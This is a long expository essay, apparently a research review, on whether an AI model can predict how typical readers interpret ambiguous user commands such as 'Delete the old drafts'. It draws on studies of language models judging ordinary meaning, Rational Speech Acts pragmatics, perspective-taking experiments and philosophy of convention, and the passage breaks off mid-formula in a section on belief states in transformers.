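The figures in the table somewhat overstate how well the models predict people's readings. Each model's row uses whichever wording of the question gave the best match with people. The researchers also used the human answers to choose each model's cut-off between "covered" and "not covered", so the 83% measures how well GPT-4 would do if somebody already knew which cut-off to use. Some of the smaller models' answers hardly varied with the story. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, three of the fifteen gave the same answer for all 138 stories.

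GPT-4's answer differed sharply from most people's in one insurance case. Belinda's policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source, such as a burst pipe or faulty appliance". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her floor and walls. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage. The question asked about the phrase "internal source", which does describe a bathtub, but most people presumably noticed that the policy covers water and the tub held paint.

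A different dataset gave a similar result. Eric Martínez drew his questions from real US cases about ordinary meaning, and Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of them. Agreement rose to 83% on questions where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez finds this encouraging because, by his measure, the courts matched laypeople's views no better. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when.

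Both positions seem reasonable to me as far as courts go, but an assistant has different alternatives.

An error rate of one in six is more tolerable for an assistant than for a judge, who has to decide the case, because the assistant can ask the user what she meant. But the assistant must be able to tell which commands readers would disagree about.

### Predicting how far readers disagree

The R² column in the table bears on this. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line through another accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no relationship. For each story, Purushothama and colleagues took the model's probability of "covered" minus its probability of "not covered", which they call $\Delta$. They then fitted the line

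$$\text{share of people who answered "covered"} \approx m\Delta + b.$$

If a model's probabilities matched the human shares exactly, $m$ and $b$ would both be 0.5. A $\Delta$ of 1 would mean everybody answered "covered", and a $\Delta$ of −1 would mean nobody did.

GPT-4's R² of 0.60 is respectable. Some of the remaining 0.40 comes from sampling error, because 30 people give only a rough estimate of how readers in general divide. When the true split is even, the standard error is about nine percentage points. If 55% of all readers would answer "covered", fewer than half would give that answer in about 23% of 30-person samples.

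The slope of the line is more worrying, because it shows that GPT-4 underestimated how much readers disagree. GPT-4's $m$ was 0.26, about half of what it should be, and its line crossed the halfway mark at $\Delta = -0.25$, which makes $b$ about 0.565. The line therefore predicts that about 83% of people answered "covered" when GPT-4 put all its probability on "covered", and that about 31% did when GPT-4 put all its probability on "not covered".

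This matters for the rule from the drafts example, under which the assistant deletes a file only if enough readers would delete it. With the stricter threshold of 91%, an assistant that treated GPT-4's certainty as the share of readers who agree would delete files it should have asked about. A designer with human data could correct the average error by using the fitted line to estimate that share, but this wouldn't help with cases like Belinda's, which lie far from the line.

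Waldon and colleagues had already found the same tendency in InstructGPT, which predicted more consensus than there was. Putting a few worked examples with human answers in the prompt reduced the problem, which is encouraging for anyone who plans to train an interpreter model on full label distributions.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026), a newer and broader comparison on a different task, also found too little variety in models' answers. The researchers asked roughly half of 500 people for the "reasonable" amount of 25 things, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, and the other half for the ideal amount. They put the "reasonable" questions to 26 models from six companies, 20 times each. On the landlord question, nearly every model answered 24 hours, while people's answers varied.

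To measure the spread, Patel and colleagues used the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between an answer and the middle answer, which they list for 22 of the questions. The models' answers were more tightly clustered than people's on 13 of these, less tightly clustered on five, and tied on four. For the length of a traffic stop, the deviation was three minutes for people and zero for models. So the models usually agree with each other more than people do, even though they come from competing companies.

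### Staying stable under rewording

For each insurance story, Purushothama and colleagues asked their question in nine ways. They asked whether John was covered, "yes or no", then "no or yes". They also asked whether he was *not* covered, and whether the model agreed or disagreed that he was covered, or that he wasn't. The last two versions were multiple-choice questions with the options in either order. The right answer about John's coverage is the same every time, but "yes" means he is covered in some versions and not covered in others.

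The 15 models and 138 stories made 2,070 pairs of a model and a story. The model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of those pairs, compared with about eight expected from coin tosses.

Most of the models weren't answering at random, however. A model that says "yes" to every yes-or-no question and always picks option A will reach conclusions that split five to four on every story, because of how the wordings are built. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama split five to four on 129 of the 138 stories, which looks much more like a fixed answering pattern than uncertainty about insurance.

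The headline number considerably understates GPT-4's consistency. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings on just five stories, but on another 63 only one wording produced a different conclusion, and on 57 more only two did. Some of the wordings are also hard for people. "Do you disagree with the statement that John is not covered?" takes a moment to work out, and the researchers wrote these variants for the models, so there is no human score for comparison. Four wordings accounted for two thirds of the differing answers, and three of those four contained "disagree", a negation or both. Without those four, the models' answers were still unanimous across the remaining wordings only 33% of the time.

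In court, a lawyer could keep rephrasing the question until the model's answer favours her client. An assistant's designer can avoid much of this problem by choosing one wording of the question and keeping it, but the command itself will still vary. Jonathan Choi came closer to testing that kind of variation when he had a language model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes, including the disputed term. Purushothama and colleagues report that he found considerable sensitivity across models, but they point out that some of the paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so human readers might have changed their answers too. For example, "Delete the outdated drafts" probably leads more readers to choose A than "Delete the old drafts" does. A good predictor's answers should change when readers' answers change and stay the same otherwise, and testing for that requires new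 human answers to each version.

GPT-4 is now old, and none of the models in this experiment were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a 2026 follow-up, Dawson Petersen, Abhishek Purushothama and Nathan Schneider collected new human judgments on similar stories and tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording, but its correlation with human judgments was still lacking. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review that covers work from Schneider's laboratory, describes the leading commercial models as less sensitive to framing than smaller ones and somewhat correlated with people's judgments. It adds that they still sometimes give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question, and recommends using them to generate arguments for and against an interpretation for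 a human judge to evaluate.

So stability seems to have improved faster than agreement with readers. This may be because a model that carefully applies the policy's definition will reach the same conclusion however the question is phrased, while people answer more by feel. If so, better reasoning won't necessarily make models better at predicting typical readings. But GPT-5 dates from 2025, and later models may be more stable and agree with readers more often.

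### Whose answers the models resemble

Nobody chose the reference population that an off-the-shelf model comes with. Patel and colleagues tried to find out which people the models resemble. They represented each group's answers to the 25 questions as a list of 25 numbers, rescaled so that dollars and days counted equally, and used cosine similarity to measure how closely the models' lists pointed in the same direction. A similarity of 1 would mean exactly the same direction.

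| Groups compared | Similarity to models | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 0.702 / 0.695 | 0.10 |
| White / non-white | 0.702 / 0.686 | 0.22 |
| 45 and over / under 45 | 0.706 / 0.691 | 0.20 |
| Bachelor's degree or more / less education | 0.706 / 0.687 | 0.25 |

The models were closer to the first group in every row, and this held for every company's models, but the differences were small. Cohen's *d* expresses a gap in standard deviations. At 0.25, the largest value here, a simulated respondent with a degree would resemble the models more closely than one without a degree would about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

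The reported significance levels make the evidence look stronger than it is. Patel and colleagues ran their tests on artificial respondents, generated by drawing an answer to each question at random from a group's real answers. The published statistics imply roughly 10,000 draws per group, but only about 250 real people had answered the "reasonable" questions, about three quarters of them white. Drawing enough artificial respondents makes any small gap statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the gap would reappear in a new sample of real people. When the researchers compared the human groups question by question, they found significant differences on only three of the 25. They call the demographic findings preliminary, which seems right.

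The models' slant on particular subjects is easier to see. When asked how long the government may reasonably detain an immigrant before deportation, people gave a median answer of 10 days and the models gave 90. People thought a car manufacturer should spend 15% of its profits on additional safety features, while the models' answer was 5%. Patel and colleagues describe the models as more favourable to government and corporations than people are, though they didn't design the questions to test for this.

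They nevertheless conclude that the models broadly track human judgments, and that no model median is wildly different from the human one. A ninefold difference on immigrant detention is hard to reconcile with that. The conclusion better fits the survey as a whole, where the distributions of answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions but were very far apart on only four. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and were told to give a number without any reasoning, so these results too may understate what current systems can do.

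Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, studied related judgments in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025). In one experiment, he repeated an earlier study of people with 127 simulated participants, each with a detailed persona. He also checked whether models reproduce a pattern in lay judgments, where legal enforceability scores highest, consent next and fairness lowest. Patel and colleagues cite his work as initial evidence that chatbots reflect some of the concepts people use in legal decisions. Arbel distinguishes a model whose answers shift in the same direction as people's when the facts change from a model whose "4" on a rating scale means what a person's "4" means. He argues that policymakers would probably rely on the second. So would an assistant that deletes a file when the predicted share of readers who think the command calls for it passes a threshold.

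The reasonableness studies are only indirect evidence about how people read commands. Someone who says that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice is stating a norm, and may not be interpreting anyone's words. Two people could agree about what "reasonable notice" means and still give different numbers. The studies are useful mainly because they show patterns that might also appear when models interpret commands, such as giving one standard answer where people give many.

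### What a text leaves unsaid

Readers also fill in what a speaker didn't say, as the office workers who chose A did when they assumed the letter would survive. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested a similar skill on contracts. They took real agreements, removed a term the parties had negotiated, and described a situation in which that term would matter. Then they asked laypeople, law students, practising lawyers and several language models to predict the missing term.

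Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students did barely better, and experienced lawyers reached 59%. The models reached 88% and also did well on more than a hundred other contracts. Their predictions depended partly on the wording of the contract. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote a contract to favour the other side, the predictions changed accordingly, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. They estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one third from the language of the particular contract. Accuracy was nearly perfect for commercially normal terms but about 60% for unusual ones.

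Both researchers have argued since 2024 that courts should use language models to interpret contracts, so they have a stake in the result. Their design does answer a common objection to that proposal, that nobody can check a model's interpretation against the truth, because it uses the term that the parties signed as the truth.

But that is a different target from the typical reading. If laypeople recover the right term half the time, a model that recovers it 88% of the time can't predict them well, because it doesn't make enough of their errors. Even if every layperson shared all of the model's mistakes, the model would agree with a randomly chosen layperson only about 62% of the time. They would agree on the 50% of answers that laypeople get right and the 12% that the model gets wrong.

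A designer therefore has to decide what counts as a mistake before choosing a model. For these contracts, a system built to recover what the parties agreed should use the model's best guess, while one built to follow ordinary readers should give the popular answer even when a better reader would know it is wrong. A general-purpose chatbot asked what a command means may give either answer, so the designer has to ask how a specific group would read the command, then check the answers against how people from that group read it.

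## Does a typical reader already guess at the speaker's intentions?

People who hear a request normally consider what the speaker is trying to get done. An office worker who labels the command "Delete the old drafts" with an interpretation probably does the same. If so, every third-party label is a conclusion about somebody's intentions. That is awkward for anyone who wants to avoid mind-modelling, because a machine that copies the labels copies conclusions about a mind, even if its designer never gave it any facts about its user.

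But the objection conflates thinking about what people in general would mean by these words with thinking about what this particular user means by them. A reader can do either, and what the designer shows her largely determines which she does.

### A reader who reasons about a speaker

Cognitive scientists have a mathematical account of this kind of reading, the Rational Speech Acts model (RSA), which goes back to *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012). Frank and Goodman showed people a few objects, told them that a speaker had used one word, such as "blue", to refer to one of them, and asked them to bet on which. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. "Blue" fits two of them, but the blue square is the better bet because a speaker who wanted the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else.

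Frank and Goodman's formula multiplies how likely a speaker was to refer to the object by how likely the speaker was to choose that word for it. They measured the first by asking a separate group to bet on which object a speaker meant by a word the group didn't know. For the second, they assumed that speakers favour words that fit few objects. The predictions correlated with people's bets at 0.99, partly because some cases were easy. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation was 0.87.

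Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build the model up in layers. For a command, let $s$ be what the speaker wants done and $u$ the words she uses:

$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, f(u,s)$$

$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, S_1(u \mid s)$$

$L_0$ is a literal reader, who rules out only the wishes that the words don't fit ($f$ is 1 if they fit and 0 if they don't). $S_1$ is a speaker who prefers words that would give the literal reader the right idea, with a deduction $C$ for the effort of producing them. The number $\alpha$, her "rationality", sets how consistently she picks the best words. $L_1$ is a reader who infers from the words what such a speaker probably wanted.

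Take the command "Delete some of the files". The speaker wants either some but not all of the files deleted, or all of them, and the reader initially considers these equally likely. The speaker can say "some" or "all" with equal effort, and $\alpha$ is 1.

Taken literally, "some" fits both wishes, because a person who deletes every file has deleted some. The literal reader who sees "some" therefore gives "not all" a probability of 0.5. "All" fits only the second wish.

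A speaker who wants everything gone has a choice. "Some" would give the literal reader a 0.5 probability of the right answer and "all" would give a probability of 1, so she says "some" $0.5/(0.5+1)$ of the time, or one time in three. A speaker who wants only some files gone always says "some". The reader who reasons about these speakers then gets

$$L_1(\text{not all} \mid \text{"some"}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.75.$$

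The entire increase from 0.5 to 0.75 comes from considering what else the speaker could have typed. The increase is larger when the speaker is more careful. If $\alpha$ is 3, a speaker who wants everything gone says "some" only one time in nine, and the reader gives "not all" a probability of 0.9.

The same reasoning works against our user, who typed "Delete the old drafts" and meant everything marked as a draft. A reader who notices that she could have typed "Delete everything marked draft", but didn't, will think it less likely that she meant that.

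The 0.75 is one reader's confidence in "not all", not the share of readers who choose it. If a hundred readers each had that confidence and had to pick one reading, all hundred would pick "not all". Frank and Goodman avoided this problem by asking for bets. A designer who asks labelers for a single choice may record full agreement even though every labeler had doubts.

*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects to the layered model of listeners and speakers. The paper finds it unclear what a purely literal listener contributes to Grice's account of how hearers work out what a speaker implies. It also argues that the so-called pragmatic speaker is really naive, since she expects her audience to take her literally. But in the paper's own analysis, a hearer who has offered Mary a coffee also assumes that she is a rational communicator. Switching to this analysis therefore wouldn't help a designer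 who wants to interpret commands without reasoning about the speaker.

RSA predicts readers' bets, but it doesn't show that they actually imagine a speaker. A reader with a simple habit of preferring whichever object has no better name would also bet on the blue square, without thinking about anyone. The speaker in the equations is also generic, with no history or tastes, and wants only to be understood with little effort. If readers do reason as the model describes and see only the words, their labels contain conclusions about speakers in general.

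### What happens as readers learn more

Now let the reader know more than the words. RSA has room for this in two places, because the context $c$ can change what the reader expects the speaker to want and how the reader expects her to talk:

$$L_1(s \mid u, c) \propto P(s \mid c)\, S_1(u \mid s, c).$$

Suppose the folder turns out to contain tax records as well as duplicates, so that hardly anybody would want it emptied. That is an ordinary setting, with nothing in it about this user. Then suppose instead that the reader knows her well. She emptied every other folder this morning, she is leaving the company, and she habitually softens her orders by writing "some" where other people would write "all". With invented but reasonable probabilities, the results are:

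| What the reader knows | Chance she wants all gone, before reading the command | Chance she says "some" if she wants all gone | Confidence in "not all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words only | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| The words and an ordinary setting | 10% | 33% | 96% |
| Everything about this speaker | 90% | 90% | 11% |

In the bottom row, the reader uses a speaker model. If a designer gave a hundred labelers all of that information and asked how they interpreted the command, nearly all of them would answer that the speaker wants the folder emptied. Their answers would meet the definition of a typical reading, but they would also be inferences about what she meant. As $c$ includes more facts about her, the first factor in the formula comes to represent her wishes and the second her habits of speech, and the difference between the two strategies disappears.

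The meaning of a command can depend heavily on its setting. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) summarises an argument by the linguist Craige Roberts that "some" suggests "not all" only under certain questions. If the assistant has just asked "Shall I clear the whole folder?", the reply "Delete some of the files" means that it shouldn't clear the whole folder. If it asked "Is there anything here I can delete to make room?", the same reply gives it much less reason to keep any of them. A labeler needs the preceding question to tell these cases apart, but she doesn't need to know who is typing.

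Experiments show that a single fact about the speaker can matter a lot to how people interpret a remark. Trott and Bergen (2018), in *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension*, gave 42 people short stories that each ended in an ambiguous remark. In one, you are in a car with a broken heater, and another character says it's really cold in here. In one version of each story, the speaker could be expected to know about the obstacle, such as the broken heater. In the other she couldn't, for example because she was absent when it came up. Participants then chose between two paraphrases of the remark, one as a request and the other as a plain comment.

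Participants chose the request 76% of the time when the speaker didn't know about the obstacle and 30% of the time when she did. So the typical reading changed from "turn on the heater" to "I'm cold" even though the words, the car and the heater were the same. A second experiment with 78 new participants gave 71% and 29%.

If a designer left out who knew what, and the two cases were equally common, about 53% of the labels would be requests. The interpreter model would learn that the remark is about equally likely to be a request or not, which is wrong in both cases.

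The "comment" paraphrase in these experiments always mentioned the obstacle, which may have reminded people to think about who knew of it. But the wording was the same for both versions, so it can't explain the gap by itself. The effect also appeared from the first story, before participants could learn what the researchers were testing.

Readers differed a great deal. Only about 17% of the first group followed the speaker's knowledge perfectly, while 19% ignored it or responded in the wrong direction. In the second experiment, participants also read a Hemingway story about a couple breaking up and answered questions about what the characters thought and felt. Their scores helped explain how strongly each person responded to what the speaker knew. This is good evidence that many readers do think about the speaker's mind, at least for remarks like this one.

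In a doctoral dissertation, Mayn found that people may take the same ambiguous utterance literally or read more into it, depending on how competent and cooperative they believe the speaker to be. When they doubt the speaker's skill, they may not do the deeper reasoning needed to look past the literal meaning.

A typical-reader system therefore differs from modelling the user only if its designer restricts the context. Labelers can still imagine a speaker. Shown only "It's cold in here", most people probably picture someone who has not yet tried the heater. But that person isn't the user, so their labels can't contain anything about her.

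### Readers who start from themselves

The opposing case begins with evidence that people often fail to take the speaker's point of view, even when following instructions face to face. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000), twenty participants each sat across from a "director", with an upright grid of sixteen slots between them. The director, a research assistant with a script, told the participant where to move objects in the grid. Some slots were closed on the director's side. In one arrangement the participant saw three candles, but the smallest was in a closed slot, so the director could see only the other two. When he asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of those two.

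Participants reached for the hidden object in 23% of such trials and moved it in 17%. Nobody reached into the closed slot when it contained something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. Eye tracking showed that, on average, participants first looked at the hidden candle more than half a second before they first looked at the right one. They also took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right candle than when there was no hidden candle.

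When Keysar and colleagues repeated the experiment with forty people who had hidden the objects themselves, those people still reached for the hidden object in 20% of trials, so failing to take in what the director could see probably doesn't fully explain the mistake.

Keysar and colleagues conclude that people sometimes interpret a speaker's words from their own perspective, then correct mistakes using what they know about the speaker's perspective. The experiments couldn't show whether that knowledge plays no part at first or only a weak one. Starting from one's own perspective takes little effort, and it usually works because speakers phrase things for their audience. *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication* also suggests that partners in a conversation can give their own perspective more weight than the other person's. Trott and Bergen describe a related theory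 by Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod, in which two people in conversation gradually come to use the same words and picture the situation the same way, so they rarely need to work out what the other thinks.

This evidence weakens the objection somewhat, because a self-centred reader chooses a label without thinking about the speaker, but it doesn't remove the objection. In more than three quarters of the trials, the participant never reached for the hidden object, so the majority reading of "the small candle" was still the candle the director could see. The researchers had also arranged the objects so that the two perspectives would conflict. Perspectives usually agree, and then nobody can tell from a label which one the reader used.

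An assistant will often face the candle problem because it can see things that its user can't. Many file browsers hide settings files, so a user who types "Delete the smallest file" means the smallest one on her screen, even if a hidden settings file is smaller. Labelers who see the assistant's complete listing will sometimes choose the hidden file, much as people reached for the hidden candle. A designer can prevent this by showing labelers only what the user sees, so that the labels reflect her viewpoint without any labeler having to think about what she knows.

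### Conventions that work without a guess

Some philosophers deny that ordinary understanding requires guessing at intentions. Ruth Millikan bases her view of language on a simple account of convention. In *Language conventions made simple*, she argues that a convention is just a pattern that people reproduce, and that it spreads partly through the weight of precedent. It requires no "rational underpinnings". People use a fork in one hand because others did so before them, whether or not they have ever thought about why. David Lewis's older, influential account, by contrast, requires people to know that others follow the convention too.

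On Millikan's view, "Close the door" belongs to a pattern in which one person says the words and another closes the door. The second person knows what to do because she has seen others do it. Millikan compares understanding speech to perception. You can learn that it is raining from the sound on the roof or from somebody who tells you, and you don't have to form a theory about the source in either case.

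An interpreter model fits this picture well, since it also learns patterns from precedent. But many phrases, such as "old drafts", belong to more than one pattern, and the reader has to recognise which precedent a particular use follows. The setting is often enough to tell. In an archive, "old" is usually judged by year, and a clerk can rely on that convention without knowing what her colleague has in mind. But if people in an office use "old" in more than one way, the setting doesn't determine which meaning a worker intends.

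Grice held that people often communicate more than the conventional meaning of their sentences, and that hearers work out these extra meanings, which he called conversational implicatures, by reasoning about the speaker. In *Imagination and Convention*, the philosopher Ernie Lepore and the computer scientist Matthew Stone argue that the category of conversational implicature "does no theoretical work". They think that language itself encodes far more than philosophers had noticed.

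*Précis of Imagination and Convention* (Lepore and Stone, 2016) uses the example "Can I have the French toast please?" On Grice's approach, the customer literally asks about a possibility, and the waiter infers that she wants breakfast. Lepore and Stone say that English gives the sentence two meanings. One only raises the question, while the other also expresses a preference that she have the French toast if the answer is yes. On their account, the waiter has to know English, but he needn't work out why anyone would ask such an odd question.

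Lepore and Stone treat pronouns similarly. In "Phil tickled Stanley and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if the poke follows on from the tickling, perhaps in revenge, and Stanley if the sentence compares two attacks on him. They think that linguistic rules connect the two halves of the sentence and that this connection determines who "him" is. Intonation, in their view, also encodes meaning. "Well, it *looked* red", said with the right rise and fall, conveys that the thing may not have been red. Commands typed to an assistant have no intonation, so they carry less conventional meaning than the same words spoken aloud.

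One might test such views on people who supposedly have trouble working out what others are thinking. If "some" conveys "not all" by a rule of language, they should still understand it that way. Mazzarella and Noveck (2021) report that autistic people do about as well as others on this kind of inference. Trott and Bergen cite a study in which autistic children understood indirect requests, including unconventional ones, but had difficulty with irony. These results don't settle the question, because they are equally consistent with the convention view and with the possibility that autistic people reason well about speakers in such tasks.

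Harris, in *Intentionalism versus The New Conventionalism*, grants that Lepore and Stone may be right about many of their examples, but denies that their general conclusion follows. One of his reasons is that if English gives the French toast sentence two meanings, something other than English has to determine which one applies. He also argues that people communicate indirectly and in ways no convention covers, and that if understanding always depends on already having conventions, it is hard to explain how anyone first acquires them.

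Ambiguity is the most damaging of these problems for an assistant. Conventions can narrow "Delete the old drafts" to a few readings, but labelers still have to pick one.

### Whether words mean anything without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that even a word's standing meaning requires speakers' intentions. Marks and sounds get their meaning only from conventions, which are arbitrary and differ between communities, so something has to determine which convention applies when a person speaks. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and can be about a car in British English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the speaker's intention, which need not be conscious, determines which English she is speaking.

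One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases directly challenges the typical reading. Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and naturally takes her to have said that a baseball bat is stuck there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If they are right, a whole audience can agree on a reading and still be wrong about what the speaker said.

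However, they also hold that conventions limit what a speaker can mean. Sita can't say the "boot" sentence to Canadians and mean the back of a car, because she has no reason to think they could recognise that intention. What she can mean depends partly on how she can expect her audience to understand her, so the typical reading has a small role in fixing the speaker's meaning.

Matthew Mandelkern, a philosopher, and Tal Linzen, a computational linguist, disagree. They think that picking up a word from a community with a history of using it is enough to refer to things with it. Somebody whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false claim from a website can still refer to him by name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Saul Kripke's example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. He got the name from the community, but he isn't talking about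 the emperor. To do that, he would also have to intend to use the name as others do.

The designer of an interpreter model doesn't need to take a side in this dispute. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the speaker's intentions make a reading correct, a reader may arrive at that reading without considering them. The Canadian who takes "boot" as footwear is right because of what the speaker intends, but he need not have thought about her intentions. And a user who types a command has intentions of her own to give her words meaning.

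### Which commands convention can settle

The answer differs from command to command, according to what a competent reader needs besides the words:

| Command | What the reader also needs |
|---|---|
| "Delete version 1 of the proposal" | The list of files |
| "Can you delete version 1?" | The convention that "can you" makes requests |
| "Delete some of the files" | The ordinary setting, such as the question she is answering |
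| "Delete the smallest file" | Which files she can see |
| "This folder is getting full" | What she knows and wants |
| "Delete whatever I won't need" | Her plans |

Readers can usually work out the first three from convention and an ordinary setting, and the fourth from a copy of the speaker's screen. For the last two, they have to guess what is in the speaker's mind, and if the designer withholds the facts about that, they will guess what an average person would have in mind.

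Whether a sentence counts as a request or a question can depend on what the speaker and listener know. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, wrote scenarios in which someone asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If the speaker doesn't know about the handle, the sentence should count as a request. If both people know, and the listener knows that the speaker knows, it should count as a real question about whether the window still opens. These are the researchers' expectations, not measured human answers, but they are plausible. Similarly, "Can you delete version 1?" stops being a routine request once the user has seen that the file is locked.

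How much freedom the assistant has also matters. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which specify what to do, from descriptions, which convey what the speaker values. The study found that instructions work better when the system has little autonomy, and descriptions when it has to act independently. Convention helps more with instructions than with descriptions. A user who says "Unmarked versions are worth keeping" is describing her preferences, and the assistant can't use the sentence well without recording that she has them.

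"Delete the old drafts" is in the middle of the table. Because the folder holds numbered versions of one proposal, most office workers would lean towards one reading, but nothing in the folder or the words suggests the reading our user had in mind. A labeler would have had good reason to favour her reading only if they knew something about her.

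## Must a system that predicts typical readings model minds internally?

Even if every labeler thinks hard about the speaker, a machine might reproduce their labels without doing anything similar. The simplest such machine is a lookup table. Suppose a designer polls office workers on ten thousand common commands, each in a stated context, and stores the results. When a user types one of those commands in one of those contexts, the program returns the share of workers who chose each reading. On those commands it is as accurate as the poll, though it stores none of the reasoning about the speaker that the workers may have used.

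But the table would have to be enormous. If a folder lists ten files, each marked as a draft or not, old or new, shared or private, and duplicated or unique, there are $2^{40}$ possible folders, about a trillion, for the single command "Delete the old drafts". Nobody can poll readers on all of them, so the designer needs a system that gives good answers for folders and commands no labeler has seen.

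### Stored reasoning

*Amortised inference* means storing the results of reasoning so that it doesn't have to be repeated. A reader who once worked out, with a confidence of 0.75, that "Delete some of the files" means "not all" can remember that result and skip the work next time. A neural network does this more flexibly than a lookup table. Training adjusts its weights until one pass through the network gives roughly the answer that the reasoning would have given. Because similar inputs get similar outputs, the network can also handle many new commands.

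A system that has stored typical readings goes wrong when a new command resembles the old ones but the same reasoning would lead to a different reading. Suppose the user has to pick from a menu that offers only "Delete some of the files" and "Delete none of the files". The 0.75 confidence in "not all" depended on the fact that a speaker who wanted everything deleted could have said "all". This user couldn't, so "some" is no evidence for "not all", and the confidence should fall back to 0.5. A reader who repeats the reasoning will notice this, but a system that has stored 0.75 will still give 0.75 unless its training included enough restricted menus for it to store the exception too.

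Success on new commands is some evidence that a system does more than retrieve answers, but a sceptic can always reply that the training data contained commands similar enough for retrieval to work.

### Povinelli's problem

Researchers who study animals have argued about a very similar reply for decades. The phrase "theory of mind", for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, comes from a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have it. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare and colleagues let a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food, one of which only the subordinate could see. Subordinates tended to go for that piece, so it looked as though they knew what their rival could see.

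The psychologist Daniel Povinelli replied that they could have followed a rule such as "avoid food that a dominant has been facing". His argument doesn't depend on the details of this experiment. A mind-reading animal has to infer a rival's mental state from something it can observe, like the direction of the rival's face, and then predict behaviour from that mental state. Another animal could predict the behaviour directly from the direction of the face. Both animals would make the same choice, so success at predicting behaviour can't by itself show that an animal reads minds.

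The argument applies almost unchanged to an interpreter model. In the broken-heater stories, readers took "It's really cold in here" as a request more often when the speaker didn't know the heater was broken. A network might predict the readers' answers by representing the speaker's ignorance. Or it might have learned that stories in which a character leaves the room early usually get the label "request".

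The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested the best-known test for separating the two explanations, the goggles experiment, in 1998, and Povinelli later took up a similar version. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, that look different only in the colour of their rims. It then meets people wearing them. Because it has never watched anyone else in these goggles, it has no rule about how such people behave and can rely only on its own experience of being unable to see.

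Kano and colleagues ran a related test with a barrier instead of goggles in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test* (2019). Apes that had found the barrier opaque looked to where a person behind it would wrongly expect an object to be. The philosopher Robert Lurz has objected that an ape in this kind of test might learn only the geometric fact that something blocks a line of gaze.

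Tests of language models face the same demand. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) adopts the criterion that no process easier than theory of mind should account for success on the test. Very few written tests clearly meet it. But researchers can record every internal value in a network, change some of them and run the same case again, which they can hardly do with a chimpanzee.

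### What an accurate predictor has to keep apart

Before looking inside, it helps to know what an accurate predictor has to contain. Call two inputs equivalent if readers respond to them in the same way:

$$(u,c) \sim (u',c') \iff q(i \mid u,c) = q(i \mid u',c') \text{ for every reading } i.$$

The log-likelihood loss is lowest when the model's estimate equals $q$. A predictor that reaches this minimum gives different outputs for any two inputs that aren't equivalent, so its internal state must also differ between them.

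If the speaker in the heater stories knew about the obstacle half the time, a network that predicted 76% requests when she didn't know and 30% when she did would have an average penalty of 0.58. One that always predicted 53% would have a penalty of 0.69. Training therefore pushes the network to retain any information in the text that reveals what she knew. An optimal predictor has to track everything about the speaker that affects readers' interpretations.

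It doesn't have to track anything else. Our user had already sent the finished proposal from another computer, but the hundred office workers didn't know that, so they would have split 70/20/10 either way. Representing that fact wouldn't make a predictor more accurate, and neither would representing facts that readers see and ignore. Where readers misjudge speakers, as when people reached for a candle that the director couldn't see, the predictor has to reproduce the misjudgement.

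This argument shows only which differences the predictor must preserve, not what form they take. A lookup table with a trillion rows would meet that requirement. The predictor may also contain more information than it needs, because the loss doesn't penalise a network for keeping information it never uses.

### Belief states in small transformers

The strongest evidence about form comes from much simpler predictors. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on symbols from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer who sees only the symbols can keep a running probability for each hidden state. If $\eta$ is the current list of probabilities and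 $T^{(x)}$ holds the chances of emitting symbol $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, then after seeing $x$ the list becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

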